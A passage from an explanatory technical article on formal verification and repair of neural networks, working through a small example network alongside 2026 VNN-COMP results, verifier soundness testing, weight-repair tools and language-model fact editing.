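y ≥ (x1 − x2) − 0.25(x1 + x2 − 0.4) + 0.1 = 0.75x1 − 1.25x2 + 0.2

The right-hand side is lowest at (0.4, 0.4), where it is zero. The bound has improved from −0.1 to 0, but "clear" requires an output above zero, so the proof narrowly fails.

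The same line appears if an integer program allows the switch a to take fractional values. At (0.4, 0.4), the solver can set a to 0.5, which gives the second node an output of 0.1 when it should be zero. The solver then reports y = 0 as a possible violation. This is a false alarm, because running the real network on (0.4, 0.4) gives y = 0.1. Meng and colleagues describe the usual response, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The verifier uses the false counterexample to find where its approximation is too coarse, refines it there, and tries again.

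### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers combine bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. If a bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier divides the problem into two parts and bounds each one separately. It drops the parts it proves and splits the rest again.

In the example, the approximation error comes from the second node, which switches on when x1 + x2 exceeds 1. Splitting there gives two cases:

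- If x1 + x2 is at most 1, the second node is off. The output is x1 − x2 + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.
- If x1 + x2 is more than 1, both nodes are on. The output is (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.1 = 1.1 − 2x2, which is at least 0.3 because x2 is at most 0.4.

This proves y ≥ 0.1 for every input in the region. The bound is exact, since the input (0.4, 0.4) gives y = 0.1. With a radius of 0.4, x2 could rise to 0.6 and the second formula would give −0.1. Branch and bound would then return a counterexample such as (0.6, 0.6), which the one-step attack from (0.6, 0.2) missed.

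A verifier can also split the input ranges. This works well for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network but poorly for thousands of pixels. PyRAT, a French verifier, splits the inputs of small networks and the nodes of larger ones. The order of the splits also matters, because a good first split can let the verifier decide whether the property holds for most of the region, while a poor one leaves two parts as hard to check as the original. Some verifiers therefore try several splits briefly before choosing one.

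SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, shows how much splitting adds. It runs PGD to look for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances (pairs of a network and a specification), while three tools that use splitting solved all 186.

### Training networks that are easier to prove

Developers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. Certified training replaces the attack used in adversarial training with a calculated upper bound on the worst loss around each example. For a classifier, this loss is calculated from the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every wrong class. Every step of the interval calculation has a gradient, so an ordinary training algorithm can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds.

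The interval bound on the example network is −0.1, although the network already meets its specification. One training step to raise this bound, with a learning rate of 0.05, has these effects:

- The final constant rises from 0.1 to 0.15, and the second node's output weight changes from −1 to −0.99.
- The second node's input weights fall from 1 to 0.96 and 0.98, and its bias falls from −1 to −1.05.
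- The highest sum that can enter the second node falls from 0.2 to 0.11.

The interval bound is now −0.99 × 0.11 + 0.15, or about 0.04, so the method that needs the least computation proves the specification without splitting. At (0.6, 0.6), which is outside the region, the output has risen from −0.1 to about 0.04. If "not clear" was the correct answer there, the training has caused a regression fault.

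On image networks, loose bounds make training too cautious. It lowers scores to exclude combinations of node values that no input can produce. Many methods therefore blend the loss from bounds with the loss from an attack. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained in this way, with up to 1,000 seconds to verify each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
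|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network provably classifies correctly throughout the radius. At 8/255 it is less than half the 73.71% robust accuracy of the leading adversarially trained network, whose robustness has been tested with attacks but not proved. Ordinary accuracy also drops much further than with adversarial training. Part of the shortfall in certified accuracy arises because the verifier leaves some images undecided. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the true figure could therefore be anywhere between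 60.28% and 74.61%.

Logical constraints can become training losses as well. A common translation gives each statement a number that is zero when the statement holds and grows as the violation gets worse:

| Statement | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| A and B | Loss of A plus loss of B |
| A or B | Loss of A times loss of B |

Suppose a designer requires "x2 ≥ 0.7 or y ≥ 0" of the example network. At (0.6, 0.6), x2 and y are each 0.1 too low, so the loss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. At (0.6, 0.75), the first condition holds, so the loss is zero whatever y is. The designer can add this loss to the ordinary training loss and minimise the sum. The added loss needs no labels, so it can be used on inputs whose exact answer is unknown, as long as people agree on a rule the answer should satisfy.

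A low loss on sampled inputs is only test evidence that the network satisfies the constraint. To get a guarantee for a whole region of inputs, the developer must either calculate the constraint's loss from bounds over that region during training or run a verifier afterwards.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, the organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect result.

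α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, came first. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who had earlier found the ACAS Xu collision paths with Tran, made Vibecheck in two months using the coding agent Claude Code.

The overall share hides large differences, and nearly a third of the instances come from a single set of small text classifiers. These are the winner's results on some of the others:

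| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Hard cases from certified training | Not given | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
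| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu. Its 186 instances check four of the ten properties from Katz and colleagues on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved every instance within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and the winner often took about two seconds.

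VGG-16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The successful proofs come from a set of only 18 specifications, so they don't show that verifiers can handle every question about a network of that size. The specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them. When fewer pixels change, fewer nodes can switch, so the verifier has fewer of them to split. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their instances undecided.

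The percentages also depend on which instances the designers chose. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets, they removed images that simple linear bounds could verify. For the transformers, they also removed images on which a strong attack succeeded. The percentages therefore measure progress on hard cases and do not estimate how many ordinary images a verifier can settle.

### Wrong answers

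In the main track, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that the organisers marked incorrect. Agate returned 955 of the 1,135 incorrect results, and its developer traced its poor result partly to a late bug that wrote out invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

These counts may be too low, because nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. A claimed proof stands unless another tool produces an input that violates the property. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances and took first place, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 instances, against 127 for the winner. Its 200 transformer results may be correct, but the competition could not confirm them. The transformer benchmark's designers had warned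 that it might not reveal unsound verifiers.

The scoring also gives credit for correct guesses. SobolBox samples a network, searches near the extreme outputs, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound, but it still received credit for 204 "proved" instances, including 115 on ACAS Xu, and gave only two wrong answers in total. Developers who need a guarantee therefore have to check how a verifier works as well as its score.

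One remedy is to make verifiers output proofs that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition. AI systems already write machine-checkable proofs about ordinary software, as Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026, but those proofs concern code, not network weights.

### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

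One can also test a verifier like any other program, by building problems whose solutions are already known. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) present VeriStress-GT, a generator for such problems, and use it to make 225 networks and regions in which the network's answer never changes.

Some networks are constructed to be hard to verify with bounds that treat nodes separately. Suppose d can be anything between −0.5 and 0.5, and two nodes compute ReLU(0.1 + d) and ReLU(0.1 − d). The inputs to the two ReLUs add up to 0.2, so the larger output is always at least 0.1, but separate bounds allow both outputs to be zero at once. These networks contain up to 128 such pairs. A one-line argument shows that they are robust, but a verifier may need many splits to prove it. Of the 14 instances of this type, PyRAT proved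 all 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6, and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, 2.

Another construction uses integer programming to find a network's exact radius and sets the test radius slightly below it. For the example network, 99.9% of the exact radius is 0.34965. The lowest output in that region is 1.1 − 2 × 0.54965 = 0.0007, so the specification narrowly holds. A verifier that counts any output within 0.001 of zero as a violation would report a false counterexample.

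Each tool had 600 seconds per instance on a machine without a graphics processor:

| Verifier | Proved | False claims of a violation | No answer | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight false claims to numerical tolerances. They also investigated the causes of the timeouts, including on older benchmarks. In the last 16 instances of a set of digit classifiers, the interval bound was below the lowest score margin found by sampling, and the gap was at least 200,000 times that margin. This suggests that loose bounds were the main obstacle there, so verifier developers would gain more from better bounds than from a faster search.

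The correct answer for all 225 instances is "robust", so a program that always printed "robust" would get a perfect score. The set can reveal false alarms but not false proofs, which are more dangerous because they can lead someone to deploy a faulty network. To look for false proofs, the team chose a radius above the exact value, where a counterexample must exist, and found a bug in a popular verifier that they do not name.

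The bug affected specifications with several wrong classes. For example, if the right answer is "cat", the verifier might check whether any input makes the network answer "dog", and then whether any makes it answer "truck". If it finds an input for "dog", the specification is false, even if it finds none for "truck". Under certain settings, the verifier returned only the result of the last check, so it reported a proof. The developers have since fixed the bug.

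The known answers are also not fully certain. For 22 instances with polynomial networks, the team searched for a violation from 50 random starting points and kept the instance if they found none. This is strong test evidence, but not a proof. The 31 exact-radius instances depend on an integer-programming solver, which calculates with limited precision.

SoundnessBench, one of the sets in VNN-COMP, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD rarely finds, so an unsound verifier is likely to report a proof. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the set's 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer also came from this set.

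### Floating-point gaps

A verifier that ignores floating-point errors can prove a property that is false of the running program, even if the verifier has no bugs. Enumeration takes these errors into account. A verifier can do so too by widening its bounds at each step, which PyRAT offers when it runs on a CPU.

The competition's organisers had to decide what counts as a counterexample when rounding can change the answer. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance on the specification, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. The example network meets its specification at a radius of 0.3499, but with a tolerance of 0.0002 on the inputs, x2 could reach 0.5501, where the output is −0.0002.

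Since 2026, an input submitted as a counterexample must lie strictly within the stated region. The organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of standard software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still change with the software or the order of the calculations. A developer can avoid most of this problem by proving the property with a margin, such as y ≥ 0.01 instead of y > 0, which leaves room for rounding errors smaller than 0.01.

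### How far verification of transformers has come

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Their attention layers multiply together values that all depend on the input, whereas a fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights.

If two values q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and at most k, so either one is a valid linear upper bound. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the product is 0.18, so k is a much tighter bound than q. If the values are swapped, q is tighter. Always using the smaller value would give the tightest result, but the minimum of q and k is not linear, and keeping both options at every multiplication makes the number of cases grow exponentially.

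Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the smaller value as q − ReLU(q − k). The techniques for bounding a ReLU then apply, and they give a family of valid bounds,

q · k ≤ (1 − α)q + αk

where α can be any number between 0 and 1. One version of their method picks 0 or 1 for each multiplication by a simple rule. A slower version adjusts all the α values by gradient descent, much as in training, until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

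They tested both versions on ten models of up to six layers that judge whether a review is positive, with 140 verification tasks per model. The slower version certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large as the best earlier method did on the six-layer models, and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. With one layer, there was little difference because errors could not build up from layer to layer.

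These proofs cover changes to only one word at a time. The network represents a word as a list of numbers, and the proof holds for every list within a small distance of the original. The proof covers a synonym only if the synonym's numbers lie within that distance. The models only classify text.

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are similarly modest. They have two or three layers, classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and are checked against perturbations of only 1/255. Their designers also replaced a standard normalisation step with a simpler one. Ladner and colleagues cite a first attempt in 2026 to extend bounds to large GPT models, but the results above are still far from proving properties of a chatbot.

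### A proof covers only what was written down

The proof that y ≥ 0.1 within a radius of 0.2 does not cover (0.6, 0.6), which lies outside that region. It also does not show that "clear" is the right answer inside the region. A person chose both the region and the required output, and either choice can be wrong.

Small changes to each pixel are easy to express mathematically, but the conditions that worry engineers, such as snow or glare, have no simple formula. One approach uses a second network to define the set of images to check. In a competition benchmark, an image generator draws a vehicle ahead of the camera from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The network being checked then uses the picture to estimate the distance. The verifier proves that this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator for a range of the five numbers. The proof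 covers every picture the generator can draw in that range, but it does not cover glare if the generator never draws it.

With text, the region a proof covers may also differ from the inputs that occur in practice. The benchmark safeNLP includes a filter that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers made variations of each sentence, used a language model to convert them to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. A proof would show that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but a new paraphrase may land outside it. The box also contains points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples that the best tools found may never occur in practice.

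The specification language also limits which properties can be verified. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not compare two runs of a network or express non-linear conditions. In a benchmark on electrical grids, the designers got around this by adding layers to the network that calculate rule violations. The verifier then proves a property of the enlarged network. If the added layers contain a mistake, the proof is still valid but might not establish the intended property. The new format removes several of these restrictions.

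One early use of the new format contains 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks. Monotonicity means that an output moves in one direction when an input rises, and checking it requires two runs of the same network. Four tools refuted all 50 properties. We cannot tell whether the networks are wrong or the specifications are unsuitable without knowing that the advisory scores should be monotonic. Boniol and colleagues left the same question open for the original safety properties.

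None of those ten original properties covers how an aircraft moves between one advisory and the next, so proving them all would not rule out collisions like those Bak and Tran found.

Finally, a yes-or-no result does not measure how serious a violation is because, as Meng and colleagues note, it does not show what share of inputs fail. About 5% of the region within a radius of 0.4 around (0.6, 0.2) produces the wrong answer. A verifier would return "false" for this region, but it would also return "false" if 90% of the region failed or if only one point did. Quantitative verification estimates the share, which helps a developer decide which of several violations to fix first.

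## Changing the weights directly

A verifier can prove that a network breaks its specification, but it doesn't fix the network. Retraining can take days or weeks, needs training data that may be private or lost, and may change the network's output on any input. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, cite these drawbacks as reasons to change a small part of the trained network instead. Such repairs usually locate the weights that seem responsible for a failure, then find better values for them.

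### Locating suspect weights

Arachne, a repair tool by Sohn and colleagues, considers only the weights that lead into the output layer. It scores each weight on gradient and forward impact. The gradient score is how fast the loss on the failing inputs changes with the weight. The forward impact is the weight multiplied by the value it receives, which is the amount it adds to the output. Arachne takes the weights with the largest gradients and keeps those for which no other weight scores higher on both measures.

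Suppose again that the example network should answer "clear" at (0.6, 0.6), where its hidden nodes output 0 and 0.2, and y = −0.1. The first node's output weight scores zero on both measures because it multiplies an output of 0. The second node's output weight has scores with an absolute value of 0.2 on both measures, so Arachne would select it.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a tool that uses Shapley values from game theory. A node's Shapley value is its contribution to the difference between the output and a reference output, averaged over every order in which the nodes could change from their reference values to their current ones. Exact values take too long to compute for a large network, so SHARPEN estimates them in a single backward pass.

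With (0.6, 0.2) as the reference, the hidden outputs go from 0.4 and 0 to 0 and 0.2, and y falls by 0.6. The first node accounts for 0.4 of this fall and the second for 0.2, so Shapley values rank the first node higher, although Arachne would ignore it. Both rankings are correct, because Arachne's scores measure what a weight does at the failing input, while Shapley values measure how much each node contributes to the difference between the output there and the output at a working input.

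The same ambiguity affects tools that look for faults in the training set-up, such as a wrong learning rate or loss function. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) found that the best conventional tool located only 31% of the known faults on average. The best figure rose to 61% when they also counted alternative fixes that worked at least as well as the known ones.

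A more useful way to test a ranking is to change the top-ranked weights and see if that repairs the network. Sun and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data to force a chosen answer. Changing the top-ranked neurons cut the trigger's success rate by 99.1%, while changing the same number of random neurons cut it by 0.5%. The choice of neurons mattered less in a network that predicted income unfairly by race, where changing the top-ranked neurons reduced unfairness by 90.8% and changing random ones reduced it by 36.4%.

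### Searching for new values

Arachne looks for new values by particle swarm optimisation. It starts with many random candidates for the selected weights, drawn to resemble the layer's existing weights. In each round, every candidate moves partly towards the best values it has found so far and partly towards the best that any candidate has found. Arachne judges candidates by

fitness = (fixed + 1) / (L_fail + 1) + (kept + 1) / (L_ok + 1)

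where "fixed" counts the failing inputs that are now right, "kept" counts the correct inputs that are still right, and L_fail and L_ok are the losses on these two sets.

Suppose the failing set contains only (0.6, 0.6), and the correct set contains only (0.6, 0.7), which should stay "not clear". Let the loss be the distance of a wrong output from zero. These are the results for three values of the second node's output weight:

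| Weight | y at (0.6, 0.6) | y at (0.6, 0.7) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (original) | −0.1 | −0.2 | 2.91 |
| −0.2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| −0.4 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 4 |

As before, a weight of −0.2 fixes one input and breaks the other, while −0.4 gets both right. Arachne is not guaranteed to find such a value. If it does, the result holds only for the inputs in the two sets.

Arachne reduced a trained CIFAR-10 classifier's most frequent type of misclassification by 27.5% without additional training data. Sohn and colleagues present it as a way to patch a network until someone can retrain it properly. According to You and colleagues, a later version searches by differential evolution, which combines existing candidates to make new ones.

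SHARPEN draws its candidate changes from a probability distribution and reshapes the distribution after each round, so that it learns which weights need to change together. Its objective penalises the fault, lost accuracy, unusual activity inside the network and large weight changes. Sun and colleagues report these relative changes:

| Fault | Network | Fault measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
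| Backdoors (average of three) | VGG13, CIFAR-10 | −98.7% | −1.0% |
| Backdoors (average of three) | ResNet18, traffic signs | −99.97% | +4.7% |
| Backdoors (average of three) | VGG16, ImageNet subset | −91.9% | −5.3% |
| Adversarial examples | VGG13, CIFAR-10 | −95.0% | −0.7% |
| Adversarial examples | ResNet18, traffic signs | −99.8% | −0.4% |
| Unfairness (average of five) | Small networks, tabular data | −78.1% | −1.8% |

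Backdoor repairs took 80 seconds on average. However, the team located the neurons by comparing the backdoored network with a copy from before the attack, and a developer who had such a copy could go back to it instead. The adversarial results are also weaker than they look. The team collected successful one-step attacks on the original network, used some of them to repair it and tested the repaired network on the rest, but an attacker would calculate new perturbations for the repaired network.

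### Solving for the smallest change

If a repair changes only the output layer, the hidden values stay the same, so the output is a linear function of the output weights and the constant. A developer can then use linear programming to calculate exactly the smallest change that meets the specification.

Suppose the example network must give y ≥ 0.05 at (0.6, 0.6). Let Δa and Δb be the changes to the output weights of the two hidden nodes, and Δc the change to the constant. The output there must rise by 0.15, so the problem is

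minimise |Δa| + |Δb| + |Δc| subject to 0 · Δa + 0.2 · Δb + Δc ≥ 0.15

Changing the constant raises the output five times as much as changing the second weight by the same amount. The smallest total change is therefore Δc = 0.15, which raises the constant from 0.1 to 0.25.

The repair also changes the answer at (0.5, 0.7), where the output rises from −0.1 to 0.05. The hidden nodes output 0 and 0.2 at this point too, so the output layer receives the same numbers as at (0.6, 0.6). If "not clear" was right at (0.5, 0.7), no change to the output layer can make both answers right. The linear program would then have no solution, which would prove that the repair must change an earlier layer.

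A small change to the weights can also alter many answers. Raising the constant to 0.25 turns about 9% of all possible inputs from "not clear" to "clear". Changing the second weight from −1 to −0.25 meets the same requirement but turns about 20% to "clear". In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) argue that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to the change in behaviour. They examined digit classifiers that an earlier method had repaired with minimal changes to the output layer. The repairs removed watermarks, images for which the network's owner had planted a chosen answer. Removing one watermark lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 96.8% to 87.5%, and removing 25 lowered it to 6.7%.

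### Repairing an earlier layer

In the example network, changing the first layer can separate the two points. Raising the first node's bias from 0 to 0.15 gives y = 0.15 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.05 at (0.6, 0.6). At (0.5, 0.7), the sum entering that node rises only from −0.2 to −0.05, so the node stays off and y is still −0.1.

Such repairs are harder to calculate, because changing an early weight also moves the boundary where nodes switch on or off. Finding a repair is then NP-hard even if only one layer may change. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, an earlier exact method could repair only three points of an ACAS Xu network after running for days.

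The paper's own method, PRDNN, avoids the problem by using two copies of the network. The original copy determines which nodes are on, and the second copy calculates the output using those settings. Changing one layer of the second copy never switches a node on or off, so the output is linear in the changes and linear programming works for any layer.

PRDNN gives two kinds of guarantee:

- For a list of individual inputs, the repaired network meets the specification at every one. The change is the smallest possible for the chosen layer, and if PRDNN finds no repair, none exists for that layer of the two-copy network.
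- For whole regions, the same holds at every point, provided that the network is made of linear pieces, as ReLU networks are. On each piece, the output takes its lowest and highest values at the corners, so PRDNN only needs to repair the corners.

On the line from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.6), the example network has two linear pieces, which meet at (0.6, 0.4). With the constant at 0.25, the outputs at the start of the line, the meeting point and the end are 0.65, 0.45 and 0.05. Because the output is linear between these points, y is at least 0.05 everywhere on the line.

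However, the repaired network's output can jump. Suppose PRDNN raises the first node's bias by 0.15 in the second copy. With x1 fixed at 0.6, y is about 0.05 just before x2 reaches 0.6. Just after, the original copy switches the node off and y drops to −0.1. Fu and Li object to these jumps because the original network had none.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested PRDNN on an ACAS Xu network that breaks one of the safety properties from Katz and colleagues. Finding all the linear pieces was feasible only for two-dimensional regions, so they repaired ten flat slices of the five-dimensional input space. This took 21.2 seconds, and they found a solution only for the last layer. The repair kept all 5,466 correct test points correct and fixed 94.7% of 5,466 known violations outside the slices. The other 290, which the guarantee did not cover, remained. Fine-tuning broke 650 of the correct points.

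PRDNN also repaired an image classifier that had originally recognised 18.6% of a set of 752 photographs. After the best repair, the classifier recognised all of them, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 percentage points, compared with at least 13.4 points for fine-tuning. PRDNN found a repair in seven of the ten layers, proved that no repair existed in two others, and ran out of time on one.

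### Keeping the original design

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a second copy. Its tool, APRNN, adds conditions to the linear program that specify which nodes must be on at each listed point. In the example, these conditions would keep the first node off at (0.5, 0.7), and the bias change of 0.15 satisfies them. APRNN can change the weights of one layer together with the biases of that layer and all later ones.

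To repair a whole region, APRNN first adjusts the network so that the region lies within one linear piece. On the line from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.6), the second node switches on halfway. Lowering its bias from −1 to −1.2 keeps its output at zero along the entire line, so y = 0.7 − x2. Because y is now linear along the line, checking its values at the two ends, 0.5 and 0.1, is enough to prove that every point on the line is "clear".

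Any network that APRNN returns meets the specification at every point of the listed regions. But the extra conditions are stricter than necessary, so APRNN may fail to find a repair that exists. A developer can then try again with different on/off settings.

APRNN also works in more than two dimensions. Tao and colleagues used it on the same ACAS Xu network, first to repair 24 five-dimensional boxes that contained violations. The repair took 56 seconds and fixed all 169,625 violations they tested outside the boxes. It also introduced violations at about 1.7 million (0.60%) of 284 million points where the original network had been safe.

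They then used 27,600 small regions to cover the whole input range of the five safety properties that apply to this network. After 102 seconds, APRNN returned a network that provably meets all five properties. However, Tao and colleagues measured side effects only for the smaller repair. Combining many regions in one linear program can force larger changes, so this network would still need testing in simulated encounters.

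Network size was less of an obstacle for APRNN than for PRDNN. APRNN made VGG19, an image classifier with 144 million parameters, classify 50 foggy photographs correctly, while lowering the network's accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.02 percentage points. PRDNN ran out of memory on the same task. Other tools check candidate repairs with a verifier, but this takes so much computation that You and colleagues used one such tool, 3M-DNN, on only one part of each network.

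### Patching a single region

REASSURE, the method of Fu and Li, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network that is active in only one linear piece. It has two parts:

- A correction p(x), which is a linear function of the inputs. Linear programming finds the correction with the smallest maximum size that makes the whole piece meet the specification.
- A support function g(x), which is 1 inside the piece and falls quickly to 0 outside it.

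With K at least as large as the largest possible correction, the patch adds

ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K)

to the output. Where g = 1, this equals p. Where g = 0, both terms are zero and the original output stands.

REASSURE would assign (0.6, 0.6) to the triangle where x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1. If y must be at least 0.05 throughout this triangle, one optimal correction is p = 0.95(x1 + x2 − 1), which raises the output at (0.6, 0.6) from −0.1 to 0.09. The point (0.5, 0.7) lies outside the triangle, so it keeps its original output if the support function is steep enough.

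The patch also makes the rest of the triangle "clear", which changes the answer for about 10% of possible inputs. Fu and Li count such changes as a benefit, since undetected failures probably lie in the same piece. The changes are a benefit only if the specification is right for the entire piece. If the developer knew the right answer only at (0.6, 0.6), the patch could cause many regression faults.

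Fu and Li prove that every faulty piece has a patch that repairs the whole piece. They also prove that, with a steep enough support function, pieces that do not touch the repaired one stay unchanged, and neighbouring pieces that met the specification still meet it. Tao and colleagues found exceptions to the guarantee of a correct repair. If two listed inputs in one piece have conflicting requirements, REASSURE returns a faulty network instead of reporting failure. Separate patches for neighbouring pieces can also make the network violate both specifications on their shared border. A developer should therefore verify the patched network.

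On a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, REASSURE repaired all 87 linear pieces that broke a rule for intruders approaching from the left. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, while PRDNN lowered it to 85.6%. REASSURE's patches added about 66 parameters per piece, or 5,700 in total, to a network that had about 3,000.

Such precise repairs may not help with similar failures. Tao and colleagues used each method to correct a small digit classifier on 100 foggy images, then tested it on 9,000 other foggy images and on ordinary ones. For comparison, they also stored the right answers to the 100 images in a lookup table:

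| Method | Gain on other foggy digits (points) | Loss on ordinary digits (points) | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 31.5 | 1.3 | 5 s |
| PRDNN | 23.3 | 2.1 | 187 s |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 s |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | Under 1 s |

On these images, the linear pieces were apparently so small that REASSURE did no more than the lookup table. Its patches also add a lot of computation and memory. Repairing 500 pieces of another digit classifier increased its size from 150,000 parameters to 318 million, and classifying one image then took a minute.

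### Editing facts in language models

Most of these methods are too limited or require too much computation for large language models. You et al. found that existing repairs become less effective as models grow, and Sun et al. name the computation needed to estimate Shapley values as an obstacle. Language model researchers have developed a separate technique, model editing, which changes a stored fact by modifying targeted weights.

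ROME, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), also locates the weights to change before editing them. They disrupted a model's internal representation of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored the original values one place at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The most influential places were in the middle layers. ROME treats a weight matrix there as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key is the set of numbers representing the subject, and the value is the set representing the model's stored information about it.

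A simplified version of the edit works on the example network's output weights, w = (1, −1). The key is the pair of hidden values k = (0, 0.2), for which w·k = −0.2. To get y = 0.05, the new value v must be −0.05. The formula

w′ = w + (v − w·k) · k / (k·k)

gives w′ = (1, −0.25). The full method also takes account of other keys the model uses, so that the edit disturbs their values as little as possible. The edit has the same limit as any output-layer repair, since (0.5, 0.7) has the same key and receives the same new value. In a language model, subjects with similar keys can change together.

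MEMIT, a successor from 2022, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Neither method comes with a proof that the model will give the new answer however a user phrases the question. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that the layers where a fact appeared to be stored were a poor guide to which layers were best to edit, so the locating step may be less useful than it seems.

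Early tests of model editing were too easy and overstated its success. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Wanli Yang, Fei Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods on ordinary question answering and found an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The rates differed mainly because earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding tokens as it predicted each next one, and stopped it at the correct length. In real use, a model has to continue from its own output, so one early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer.

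Repeated edits make these problems worse, because each one changes weights that earlier edits and other knowledge depend on. The same evaluation found that current methods failed drastically after 1,000 successive edits. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a single ROME edit can sometimes make a model fail at unrelated tasks.

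## How the fixes compare on the same models

The repair results so far come from different networks and test conditions, so they cannot show which fix works best. You et al. ran 16 repair methods on the same five image classifiers. They had found 36 published methods but left out 19 that they could not reproduce or adapt.

Six of the 16 methods, including FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD, retrain or fine-tune the whole model. Eight, including Arachne, change selected neurons. The other two, REASSURE and 3M-DNN, work on layers.

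| Dataset | Task | Layers in the network | Original accuracy | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 8 | 97.90% | 5,000 |
| UTKFace | Faces, two classes | 11 | 90.33% | 1,976 |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects, ten classes | 42 | 86.22% | 5,000 |
| CIFAR10S | CIFAR-10 with some pictures in grey | 69 | 65.54% | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 249 | 71.70% | 25,000 |

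Methods that needed extra data took it from a separate repair set. The comparison used a validation set to choose which version of each repaired network to keep, and used the test images only for the final measurement. This avoids the data leaks that may have inflated the original results of FSGMix and DeepRepair. Each method ran three times on each network, mostly with its designers' recommended settings.

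### What the methods fixed and broke

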